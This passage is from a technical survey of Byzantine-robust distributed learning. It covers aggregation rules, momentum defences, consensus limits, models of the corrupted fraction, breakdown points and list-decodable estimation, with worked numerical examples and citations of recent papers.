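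The more the honest replies differ from one another, the more bias an adversary can hide. According to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), the largest deviation among the honest replies bounds the bias of most leading robust rules.

Stricter filtering can discard unusual honest replies, which carry information. In 2020 Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 16 machines, all of them honest. Each digit was half as common as the one before, and each machine used one example per round. With the coordinate-wise median, Krum or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all replies), the classifier learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data, because these rules treated the gradients for rare digits as outliers. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

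### Small errors that add up

Training repeats the estimate many times, which helps the adversary. Random errors from truthful machines vary in direction between rounds and partly cancel, so after $T$ rounds errors of typical size $s$ add up to about $s\sqrt{T}$, while a constant bias $b$ from the adversary adds up to $bT$. With $s = 0.08$ and $b = 0.15$, the random errors add up to about 0.8 after a hundred rounds and the bias adds up to 15.

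The drift does not continue forever if the loss surface is bowl-shaped, because the true gradient grows as the model moves away from the best parameter. Take a one-dimensional loss $F(w) = \lambda w^2/2$, which has its minimum at zero. Its gradient is $\lambda w$, and a bias of $-b$ cancels it at

$$w = \frac{b}{\lambda}, \qquad\text{where the excess loss is}\qquad F(w) = \frac{b^2}{2\lambda}.$$

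More rounds do not reduce this error. The flatter the bowl, the further the model ends up from the best parameter.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a large class of methods cannot escape an error of this kind. Their theorem covers any method whose output would stay the same if somebody shuffled the machines' names in every round. That includes all methods that look only at the current round's replies, such as ordinary training with the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. If honest gradients have variance $\sigma_g^2$, there are problems on which every such method keeps an excess loss of at least order

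$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma_g^2}{\lambda},$$

however long it trains. This is the error that a bias of order $\sigma_g\sqrt{\alpha}$ would leave in the one-dimensional example.

Two research groups had already exposed the weakness in practice, publishing attacks on neural networks in 2019 and 2020. These attacks hide small, coordinated changes within the natural variation of gradients from honest machines. Karimireddy and colleagues tested one such attack on a small image classifier with 25 machines, five of them bad. Every robust rule they tried lost significant accuracy when it used no information from earlier rounds.

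Their remedy was momentum on each machine. Instead of its latest gradient $g_{i,t}$, an honest machine sends a running average,

$$v_{i,t} = (1-\gamma)\,g_{i,t} + \gamma\, v_{i,t-1}.$$

If the noise is independent from round to round, this eventually multiplies its variance by $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 1/19, so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value. In the ten-machine example, the honest replies would then lie between about 9.93 and 10.07, so a constant reply of 10.3 would stand out. An adversary that stayed inside the narrower range could bias the median by only about 0.03.

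In the experiments, momentum generally improved all the rules. The best-performing rule limits how far each reply can pull the average away from the previous round's result. Its accuracy under this attack was close to that of training without attackers. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) had pursued the same goal by using stored gradients to reduce the noise in new ones. It also reported that the same attacks do less damage when honest gradients vary less.

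Momentum works only if a machine's past replies carry information about its present one. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the adversary can corrupt a different set of machines in every round, their lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. Chen and colleagues' method does not use memory, so they can allow the set to change, but their error bound grows with $\sqrt f$.

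### Robust rules in 2025 and 2026

Ruan and colleagues analyse any rule with a finite robustness coefficient $\kappa$. When all honest data come from one distribution, training without momentum leaves an average squared gradient of order $\kappa\sigma_g^2$, and they prove that no better general bound is possible. With momentum, this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Momentum does not remove the error that arises when honest machines hold different data, because those differences persist from round to round.

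*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) also concludes that a robust aggregation rule is not enough for a provable guarantee. According to the paper, a 2023 method that combines such a rule with variance reduction has the best guarantees.

The server must also estimate how much the honest replies vary, without knowing which ones are honest. Many efficient rules with strong guarantees assume the server can compute this variance. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that does not need to compute it explicitly and remained effective in tests with 20% corruption.

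Experiments still show large drops in accuracy under well-designed attacks. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, trained an image classifier with ten categories on 25 machines, five of them compromised. The machines used momentum, and the server's robust rule combined their replies in small groups before taking a geometric median. In one test, the attacker tried four false messages against the server's rule before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with plain averaging, no better than guessing, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the robust rule. Malinovsky and colleagues say that a drop of this size rules out any general claim of security.

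Under milder attacks, plain averaging matched or beat the robust rule, as in the ten-machine example. Overall accuracy can also understate the damage to some categories. With the robust rule, an adaptive attack lowered overall accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the worst category fell from 72.4% to 25.1%. The honest machines held quite different data in these tests, so the scatter that hid the attack did not come from random noise alone.

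### Agreement with and without a server

All these results assume that a trustworthy server collects the replies. Without one, the machines first have to agree on what each of them reported, because a Byzantine machine can send 10.3 to one peer and 9.7 to another. In the ten-machine example, an honest machine that receives 10.3 from all three Byzantine machines computes a trimmed mean of 10.15, while one that receives 9.7 from all three computes 9.85.

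Lamport and colleagues show why three machines cannot tolerate even one traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. If the first lieutenant hears "attack" but the second reports hearing "retreat", the first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave different orders. He has to obey the commander in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who really heard "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

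The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let $m \le 3f$ generals reach agreement despite $f$ traitors among them. Three generals could then each simulate about a third of the group, at most $f$ generals each. A traitor among the three would control at most $f$ simulated generals, so the procedure would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Agreement therefore requires $m > 3f$, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works whenever this holds.

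Unforgeable signatures let loyal generals agree despite any number of traitors, because the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. The same procedure handles crashes. A machine that crashes may have sent its last message to only some of its peers, but it never lies about what others sent, so its messages are as trustworthy as signed ones. Synchronous agreement therefore remains possible despite any number of crashes, as long as one machine keeps running.

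Synchrony is essential because the machines need a time limit to tell a silent peer from a slow one. Lamport and colleagues note that such a limit requires roughly synchronized clocks and a known maximum message delay. Without such clocks and with no minimum message delay, agreement is impossible even when the only fault is a failure to send a message.

Honest machines can agree on values that are incorrect. If eight of ten machines are bad, signatures ensure that the two honest ones have the same ten numbers, but the bad machines still determine the median.

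| Setting | Condition | Largest $f$ for ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among peers, crashes only | $f < m$ | 9 |
| Agreement among Byzantine peers, signed messages | any $f$ | 9 |
| Agreement among Byzantine peers, unsigned messages | $m > 3f$ | 3 |
| Estimation with a trusted server, Byzantine machines | $m > 2f$ | 4 |

The first three conditions assume that every machine can reach every other. When some links are missing and peers relay unsigned messages over two-way links, *Resilient distributed machine learning* (Su, 2021) also requires that the remaining machines stay connected after any $2f$ machines are removed.

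A trusted server makes agreement unnecessary because it receives one reply from each machine and broadcasts one result to all of them. The only remaining problem is accuracy, for which an honest majority is enough. Chen and colleagues' method can come arbitrarily close to that limit, since it works whenever $m \ge 2(1+\epsilon)f$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. Krum needs slightly more than an honest majority, $m > 2f + 2$, so with ten machines it tolerates three bad ones, whereas the median tolerates four.

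## How a corrupted fraction is stated

The median withstands four bad machines out of ten, but that limit is useful only with a rough estimate of how many will be bad. In theorems, this assumption appears as a corrupted fraction, α. It can represent a fixed count or a probability, and the server may or may not have its value. The bad machines may change from round to round, and the adversary may pick them before or after it sees the honest data.

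### A count, a limit or a probability

Let $B$ be the set of corrupted machines. Papers use three versions of the assumption:

$$|B| = \alpha m, \qquad |B| \le \alpha m, \qquad |B| \sim \text{Binomial}(m, \alpha).$$

In the binomial version, each machine is bad independently with probability α. Yin and colleagues assume an exact count of bad machines when they prove how well their methods perform. They use the binomial version to prove that no method can do better, because it makes the analysis slightly easier, and they believe the result extends to the exact count.

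Stating the exact number of corrupted machines usually leads to the same guarantee as stating an upper limit. A Byzantine machine may send any message, including the honest one, so a worst-case bound for exactly $f$ Byzantine machines also covers any smaller number. This reasoning applies directly when the target is the true parameter $w^*$. But if the target is the average loss of the honest machines, counting a well-behaved machine as corrupted removes its data from the target.

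With independent probabilities, no limit below $m$ is certain. For $m = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the expected number of bad machines is six, and the chance of at least $j$ is

$$P(|B| \ge j) = \sum_{i=j}^{20} \binom{20}{i}\, 0.3^i\, 0.7^{20-i}.$$

At least half of the machines are bad with probability 4.8%, and more than half are bad with probability 1.7%. A server that trims six values from each end trims too few 39% of the time.

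Adding machines solves only part of this problem. With 200 machines, the chance that half or more are bad is less than three in a billion, but the chance that more than 60 are bad is still close to one half, because 60 is the average. A server that converts the probability into a count of bad machines therefore needs a margin above the average.

### When the server assumes the wrong number

Chen, Su and Xu assume that the server has an upper limit on the number of bad machines, since it can estimate that number from records of past failures. This is plausible for broken hardware, but those records don't cover an attacker who has not acted yet. In practice the server has to use a guess $\hat f$, and a trimmed mean uses $\beta = \hat f/m$.

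A guess that is too low can ruin the estimate. In the earlier example, seven honest machines reported values from 9.7 to 10.3 and three bad ones sent 1000. If the server trims only two values from each end, one 1000 remains among the six values it averages, and the output is about 175. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses the trimmed mean to prove more generally that a rule robust to $\hat f$ bad machines may offer no bound at all when there are more.

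A guess that is too high leaves the error bounded but larger. Recall that the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ compares a rule's squared error with the spread of the honest replies. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that any rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ bad machines, when only $f \le \hat f$ are actually bad, has

$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{m - f - \hat f},$$

and they construct a rule that comes within a constant factor of this.

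The bound follows from a simple case. Suppose $\hat f$ machines reply 1 and the other $m - \hat f$ reply 0. The rule has to allow for all the 1s being false. The honest replies would then all be 0, so the rule must output 0. But if only $f$ machines are bad, all the 1s may be honest and $f$ of the 0s false. The honest average is then $\hat f/(m-f)$, and the honest variance is $\hat f(m-f-\hat f)/(m-f)^2$. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives the bound.

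For 20 machines of which two are really bad, it works out as follows.

| Server guards against | Smallest possible κ | Error, in standard deviations of the honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same construction shows that guarding against corruption can mean discarding honest replies that differ from the majority. Suppose 20 hospitals are all honest, but nine treat a different kind of patient and reply 1 while the rest reply 0. A server that guards against nine corrupted hospitals must output 0, although the true average is 0.45.

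Setting $\beta$ above $\alpha$ does less harm when honest data all come from one distribution. Yin and colleagues bound the trimmed mean's error by a term of order $\beta/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt{nm}$, so setting $\beta$ to $2\alpha$, for example, does not change the order of the error. With 100 points on each of 100 machines and no bad machines, $\beta = 0.2$ still adds 0.02 to a bound that would otherwise be 0.01, ignoring constants.

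Papers disagree on what to do when $f$ is unknown. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) suggests setting $\hat f$ to the largest number the rule can resist, and shows that its two rules then stay robust but become less accurate. Chen, Zhang and Huang recommend overestimating by as little as possible. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, which can make the error unbounded, but in a system like the 20 hospitals the maximum setting can make the rule ignore a large honest minority.

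The median has no parameter to choose, but it still has the drawback of trimming. With 20 machines and no corruption, a result that Chen, Zhang and Huang cite gives the median a coefficient of 9/11, the same as a trimmed mean that discards nine values from each end.

### Whether the bad machines stay the same

With a fixed set, the same machines are bad in every round. A changing set $B_t$ need only satisfy $|B_t| \le f$ in each round $t$. The method of Chen, Su and Xu, which allows changing sets, also works if an attacker corrupts the local data of at most $f$ different machines over the whole run.

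A rule that uses only the current replies requires only a limit on the corrupted fraction in each round. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that such rules therefore offer a stronger guarantee in theory, although they are weak against small hidden biases. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, momentum, requires the set of corrupted machines to stay fixed because it relies on each machine's past replies.

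Momentum's weakness is that it preserves old corruption. If a corrupted machine becomes honest, its running average still contains a share $\gamma^s$ of the old content $s$ rounds later. After 20 rounds, that share is 12% for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 82% for $\gamma = 0.99$.

In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. Eight of the 17 machines were bad at any time, and a new eight were drawn at random at regular intervals. With $\gamma = 0.9$, training still worked well when the set changed every 20 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it failed even when the set changed only every 100 rounds. When the set changes every 20 rounds, 100 rounds include five draws, and about 96% of the machines are bad at least once. A running average that reaches back 100 rounds then includes hardly any machines that stayed clean throughout.

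Their own method, DynaBRO, reduces noise within a round instead of across rounds. The server draws a random whole number $J$, which equals $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$, and each honest machine computes $2^J$ gradients at the current model. The server applies its robust rule to the machines' averages over 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ gradients. If $\hat g^0$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^J$ are the three results, it steps along

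$$\hat g^0 + 2^J\left(\hat g^J - \hat g^{J-1}\right).$$

The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing $J$, so on average the intermediate results cancel and leave the result for the largest permitted batch, which contains about $T$ gradients in a run of $T$ rounds. Yet each machine computes only on the order of $\log T$ gradients per round in expectation. The final method also checks whether the last two results differ by more than noise could explain. If they do, the server uses $\hat g^0$ alone.

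Because nothing carries over from one round to the next, changes to the set of corrupted machines do harm only if they happen partway through a round. Dorfman and colleagues prove that about $\sqrt T$ rounds with such changes leave the speed of convergence essentially unchanged. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of these rounds. This is compatible with the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that convergence is impossible if the set changes every round, because in their setting an honest machine computes only one gradient per round, whereas DynaBRO assumes that machines usually stay honest long enough to compute several.

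One version of DynaBRO also works when α is unknown, but it requires bounded noise in honest gradients and tolerates fewer changes. The theory assumes that all honest machines draw from the same data, which suits volunteers who share a dataset better than it suits hospitals.

Phones raise a related problem, because only a few take part in each round. Even if the same phones are bad throughout, their share of the participants varies. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, work out how often a safe overall fraction produces an unsafe round. If $k$ of the $m$ machines take part at random, the probability that exactly $j$ of them are bad is

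$$\frac{\binom{f}{j}\binom{m-f}{k-j}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

If 20 of 100 machines are bad and ten participate in each round, at least half of the participants are bad in 2.5% of rounds. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 92%. Maric and Abbas stress that such a round violates the theorem's assumption but may not ruin the model, because the damage depends on what the bad machines send.

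Larger samples make these rounds rare. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove that the bad share stays at or below $b$ in all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $p$, if

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(b,\alpha)}, \qquad D(b,\alpha) = b\ln\frac{b}{\alpha} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ lies between α and 1/2. If the formula asks for more machines than exist, the server has to use all of them. For $\alpha = 0.2$, 1,000 rounds and 99% confidence, 55 machines per round are enough to keep the bad ones in the minority. Keeping them to 30% takes about 410.

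*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) avoids the need for large samples by storing the latest momentum from every machine. In each round, the server updates the participants' entries, shrinks all the old values slightly and applies its robust rule to all $m$ entries. The fraction of entries from bad machines then equals the fraction of bad machines overall, even if most new replies come from bad machines. In an image-classification test with 20% bad machines and 10% participation, this method was the most accurate. It works only if the server can match each reply to a stable identity.

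Random sampling also assumes that bad machines take part no more often than honest ones. Let bad machines participate with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$. Maric and Abbas put the expected bad share of participants at roughly

$$\frac{f p_B}{f p_B + (m-f) p_H}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 phones are bad and always available, while each honest phone is available a tenth of the time. A typical round then has 100 bad participants and 90 honest ones, so bad phones are 10% of all phones but 53% of the participants. The attacker can also wait for rounds with few participants. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server skip or delay those rounds and limit the weight of machines that participate unusually often.

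### Chosen before or after seeing the data

Statisticians distinguish adversaries by what each one knows when it acts. Suppose each honest reply is an independent draw from a distribution $P$. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines three models, stated here for replies from $m$ machines.

- **Huber contamination:** the adversary chooses a distribution $Q$ in advance, and every reply is an independent draw from the mixture $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$.
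- **Oblivious contamination:** the adversary chooses $\alpha m$ machines and their messages before the honest replies exist. It may coordinate the messages.
- **Adaptive or strong contamination:** the adversary sees all $m$ honest replies, then chooses which $\alpha m$ to replace and what to put in their place.

Huber's model would suit phones drawn at random from a large population in which a share α runs a tampered app with a preset behaviour. Since any draw may come from $Q$, the number of bad replies is random, and Li and Neykov note in *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* that only its expected value is fixed. The 4.8% risk that half of 20 machines are corrupted applies here too. An oblivious attacker could be someone who programs a group of machines together and then loses contact with them. It is hard to keep assuming that the attacker is oblivious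 after the first round of training, because the model the server broadcasts carries information about the honest replies.

The usual Byzantine adversary falls between oblivious and adaptive when the set of corrupted machines is fixed in advance but their messages depend on what honest machines send. An adversary that can choose the machines after seeing the reports is somewhat more powerful. Suppose ten machines would truthfully report 9.6, 9.7 and so on up to 10.5, with a median of 10.05. An adversary that controls three random machines and sends very large numbers raises the median by about 0.21 on average. If it sees the reports first and takes over the three lowest machines, it raises the median by 0.30.

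Some procedures are far more sensitive than others to what the adversary has seen. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that accepts a series of coin flips if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 fair flips, an adversary that sees the results can always reach a multiple of 100 by changing at most 50 flips. If an oblivious adversary fixes 50 flips in advance, the remainder when the number of heads is divided by 100 is still almost uniformly random, so the test accepts about 1% of the time.

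Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a simple change removes this advantage. Take any algorithm that needs $k$ data points to succeed against an oblivious adversary. Collect a larger sample of $M$ points, let the adaptive adversary corrupt it, then pick $k$ points at random and run the algorithm on those. The adversary does not know which points the algorithm will use, so it cannot tailor its changes to them. The selected points behave almost like independent draws from a slightly altered distribution, which is all that an oblivious adversary could have produced. (Their oblivious adversary alters the distribution itself, so it is slightly more general than the version above.) No test can tell the two situations apart with an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$ if $M$ is of order

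$$\frac{k^4 (\ln D)^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $D$ is the largest number of values to which the adversary can change a single point.

The theorem covers every common type of corruption, but the larger sample is sometimes unavoidable. Mean testing is the problem of deciding whether a $d$-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction has mean zero or a mean at least $\delta$ from zero. Canonne and colleagues determined how many samples this requires, up to logarithmic factors. For $d$ = 1,000,000, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, their formulas give the following figures, ignoring constants and logarithms.

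| Corruption | Term that dominates | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\sqrt d/\delta^2$ | 100,000 |
| Oblivious | $d^{2/3}\alpha^{2/3}/\delta^{8/3}$ | 215,000 |
| Adaptive | $d\alpha^2/\delta^4$ | 1,000,000 |

This gap is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which allows the sample size to grow polynomially. It may also be of little practical use, because the test that exploits it takes too long to run, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that every fast test needs the larger sample even under Huber contamination.

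Blanc and Valiant describe another gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries. To estimate how many equally likely values a distribution has, one can count repeats in a sample. For $N$ values, about $\sqrt N$ samples suffice even if an oblivious adversary removes some of the data. An adaptive adversary that sees a small sample can delete exactly the repeats, so the task then takes about $N$ samples. With infinitely many possible values, the equivalence can fail. They cite a later paper that constructs a learning task that is possible against an oblivious adversary but not an adaptive one, however large the sample.

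Canonne and colleagues note that estimating a mean, the central task in distributed learning, takes the same order of samples whether or not the adversary can see the honest replies. Blanc and colleagues prove more broadly that algorithms perform about equally well against both kinds of adversary, without any subsampling, if they use the data only through approximate averages of functions of single points. Hiding the honest replies from an attacker therefore seems to help little in ordinary estimation.

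When the corrupted unit is a machine, the sample size in these theorems is the number of machines. An algorithm that needs 20 replies would require about $20^4$ = 160,000 machines before constants and the other factors, which is too many for networks of hospitals or data centres. The theorem also assumes a single sample of independent draws, whereas training reuses the same machines for many rounds. Finally, the server must keep its random selection secret until the replies arrive, which is impossible in the model of Chen, Su and Xu because the adversary knows the server's random numbers.

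### Where the number comes from

Many papers choose α to test a method to its limits, and the chosen value can be far from what a real system would face. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) objects that leading attack papers assume up to 25% compromised clients and defence papers up to 50%. Its own experiments on systems of 1,000 to 34,000 clients use at most 1%.

The argument is based on what it would cost to compromise devices. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their protections, pay for access to a large network of hijacked devices, or hijack devices through a popular app or software component. At $25 each, buying 1% of 34,000 phones would cost $8,500 and buying 25% would cost $212,500, not counting the technical work.

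Where registration is weak, fake clients are much cheaper than compromised ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at about $1 and a compromised one at about $100. With $h$ honest clients, an attacker needs $\alpha h/(1-\alpha)$ fakes to reach a fraction α. In one experiment, the attacker added 850 fakes to 3,400 honest clients, a 20% share, for $850. Accuracy fell from 87.5% to 80.0% although the server limited the size of each update. A 30% share cost $1,458 and lowered accuracy to 70.5%. Compromising 5% of the 3,400 real clients would have cost $17,000. Whether α stays low therefore depends on how strictly the operator checks identities.

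Shared software also undermines the cost argument, because one flaw can expose many devices at once. If each of 10,000 phones is compromised independently with probability 1%, the number of bad phones will almost always be between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that 60% of the phones share a component that an attacker has a 1 in 60 chance of taking over. The expected fraction is still 1%, but the actual fraction is either zero or 60%, and at 60% no aggregation rule can help.

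Common ownership has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If every pair of machines has correlation $r$ in whether they are bad, the variance of the corrupted fraction is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}\left(1 + (m-1)r\right).$$

With $r = 0$ this variance shrinks as machines are added, but with any fixed positive $r$ it levels off at $\alpha(1-\alpha)r$. Suppose the 20 machines with $\alpha = 0.3$ belong to four owners with five machines each, and each owner is dishonest with probability 0.3. At least half of the machines are corrupted if two or more owners are dishonest, which has a 35% chance, compared with 4.8% when machines fail independently.

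Recent experiments still use large fractions. Otsuka and colleagues tested 20%, and Malinovsky and colleagues compromised five of 25 machines in 2026. These are test settings rather than estimates, and there appear to be few public counts of how many clients attackers control in running systems. ByteDance measured 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, but this rate is for faulty chips and provides little evidence about attackers. A percentage estimated from millions of phones also can't be applied to a group of four hospitals, because a single corrupted hospital is already 25% of the group.

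## Why no estimator survives a corrupted half, and what can be promised beyond it

A method's breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted machines at which its error can no longer be bounded. A single Byzantine machine can break the plain average, while the median's error stays bounded until half the machines are corrupted. No method has a higher breakdown point than the median, and an example with ten machines is enough to prove this.

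### Two worlds with the same replies

Suppose a server wants to estimate a mean and knows that at most five of its ten machines are bad. Machines 1 to 5 send replies scattered around 0, and machines 6 to 10 send replies scattered around 5. Two different situations could have produced these replies.

- **World A:** the true mean is 0. Machines 1 to 5 are honest, and the other five have invented data centred at 5.
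- **World B:** the true mean is 5. Machines 6 to 10 are honest, and the other five have invented data centred at 0.

If the invented data have the same spread as real data, the replies look exactly alike in both worlds. The server therefore gives the same answer $a$ in both, and since

$$|a - 0| + |a - 5| \ge 5,$$

it is off by at least 2.5 in one of them. Nothing is special about the number 5. If the two groups lie a distance $D$ apart, the error is at least $D/2$ in one world, and the adversary can make $D$ as large as it likes. Tossing a coin does not help the server either. Whatever the coin shows, the answer is at least $D/2$ from one of the two means, so in one of the worlds the server is that far off at least half the time.

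More data on each machine would bring the replies within each group closer together, but there would still be two groups. The adversary also needs very little power, because its machines follow the protocol on false data and only have to agree on a number in advance, without seeing any honest reply. If seven of the ten machines are bad, three of them can imitate the honest three at a different value, while the other four send the same arbitrary messages whichever value is true.

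With four bad machines the argument fails. Six replies would lie near one value and four near the other, and the four could be the honest ones only if six machines were bad, which the assumption rules out. So $m > 2f$ is necessary, and it is also sufficient when all honest data come from one distribution. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of scenarios to prove that the limit on bad machines can be lower when honest machines hold different data.

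### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that nothing in a reply marks it as honest, that the server has no information besides the replies, and that the server must give a single answer. If any one of these assumptions fails, the server can cope with a corrupted majority.

Crashes violate the premise that corrupted replies are unmarked, because the server can see which replies are missing. Even if 90% of the machines crash at random, the average of the remaining replies has an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt{nm/10}$, about three times the error with no crashes. In the ten-machine example, five crashes would leave five replies near 0 in one world and five near 5 in the other, so the server could tell the worlds apart. Digital signatures would not mark corrupted replies in this way, because a signature proves who sent a reply but not that the reply is true.

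Extra information can be as simple as a known range. If the mean is known to lie between 0 and 1, a server can answer 0.5 and be off by at most 0.5. A small set of trusted data is much more useful, and in some settings, letting the server return several answers is too.

### A short list with a good answer on it

In the ten-machine example, a server that may answer "0 or 5" is right whether the truth is 0 or 5. Balcan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2008 under the name list-decodable learning, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed it in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). A method succeeds if it returns a list of limited length with at least one answer within a stated distance of the truth.

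The server's list of answers needs about $1/(1-\alpha)$ entries, where $1-\alpha$ is the fraction of honest machines. If only two of ten machines are honest, the other eight can form four false pairs, with the machines in each pair agreeing as closely as the two honest ones do. The server then needs five answers, one for each pair.

It does not need many more, provided it accepts a coarse answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, sketch a proof for honest replies that follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Call a candidate mean plausible if a share $1-\alpha$ of the replies could have come from such a distribution around it. Suppose there were $4/(1-\alpha)$ plausible candidates, all far apart, and assign every point in space to its nearest candidate. At least half of each candidate's distribution falls in its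 own region, so each region contains at least a share $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the replies. Together the regions would contain

$$\frac{4}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 2$$

times as many replies as there are, which is impossible. "Far apart" here means a distance of at least $10\sqrt{\ln(1/(1-\alpha))}$.

This proves that a short list exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. When the data has many dimensions, even honest replies lie far from their mean and from each other, so the groups are hard to find. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm first gives every data point its own parameter vector. It minimises the total loss while forcing the vectors into a small ellipse, and it removes points that distort the ellipse too much. It then clusters the remaining vectors and repeats the procedure within each cluster.

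For mean estimation, let $\sigma^2$ now be the largest variance of a data point in any one direction. Given at least $d/(1-\alpha)$ points, Charikar and colleagues return a list of order $1/(1-\alpha)$ candidates, and with high probability one of them has an error of at most order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/(1-\alpha))}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Their α is the honest fraction, so their formulas look different. The same algorithm returns a single answer if at most 49% of the points are corrupted.

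When the theorem is applied to machines, each reply counts as one point and $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, for $\alpha = 0.9$, $\sigma = 1$, 100 data points per machine and 1,000 dimensions, the best candidate is off by about 0.55, whereas one honest machine's own estimate is off by about 3.2. The theorem requires about 10,000 machines for an error of 0.55, and adding more would not reduce it.

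Later algorithms were faster, or more accurate under stronger assumptions. For normally distributed data with $\sigma = 1$, the error can fall to order $\sqrt{\ln(1/(1-\alpha))}$, and no list of polynomial length in $1/(1-\alpha)$ can do better. Chen, Compton and colleagues asked what a longer list could achieve. They prove that an error of $\varepsilon$ requires a list of length

$$\exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{\ln^2(1/(1-\alpha))}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

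where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor, and that this length is also enough. It does not depend on the dimension, but it grows extremely fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With 75% corruption and the constant set to one, the list has about 7 entries for an error of 1, about 2,200 for an error of 0.5, and more than $10^{13}$ for an error of 0.25.

### Data that arrive in batches

Each machine supplies a batch of $n$ data points that is either entirely honest or entirely suspect. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied such batches when nearly all machines are honest and left open the case where only a minority are.

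Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, solved a version of this problem for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. When every source supplies only one data point, the known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with a power of $1/(1-\alpha)$, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable. With batches of somewhat more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ points, their algorithm takes only polynomial time. It returns a list of at most $4/(1-\alpha)^2$ candidates, the best of which has an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt{n(1-\alpha)}$ up to logarithms, where $\sigma$ is the noise in a single measurement.

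The batch size matters because of how the error shrinks from one step to the next. Suppose the current guess is a distance $r$ from the true weights. An honest source's average gradient then has noise of about $r/\sqrt n$ in any one direction. An estimator that relies only on variances can turn this into an error of about

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{n(1-\alpha)}}.$$

The new guess is better than the old one only if $n$ is larger than $1/(1-\alpha)$. With one data point per source, this method makes no progress.

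Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, reduce the required batch size by also using how rarely honest data stray far from their average. For any fixed $\delta > 0$, batches of order $(1-\alpha)^{-\delta}$ are enough, and the error is of order $\sigma(1-\alpha)^{-\delta/2}/\sqrt n$. This requires a stronger assumption about the data, and the number of sources and the running time grow as $\delta$ shrinks. Each step produces several candidates for every existing one, so the algorithm prunes the list, keeping a candidate only if it fits a large enough share of the sources better than any distant candidate does. The final list has order $1/(1-\alpha)$ entries. If 1% of the sources are honest, that is about 100, ignoring constants, compared with up to 40,000 in the earlier result.

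For some purposes, a list is enough. Das and colleagues point out that a source can set aside part of its own data and use it to pick the entry that fits best. If hospitals treat different kinds of patients, each could find the model for its own kind this way, and the server would not have to decide which hospitals to believe.

### A few trusted points to choose from the list

A server that needs one answer can use data it knows to be genuine to choose it. In this setting, which Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning, the server has a large untrusted dataset with an honest fraction of $1-\alpha$ and a small verified set from the true distribution.

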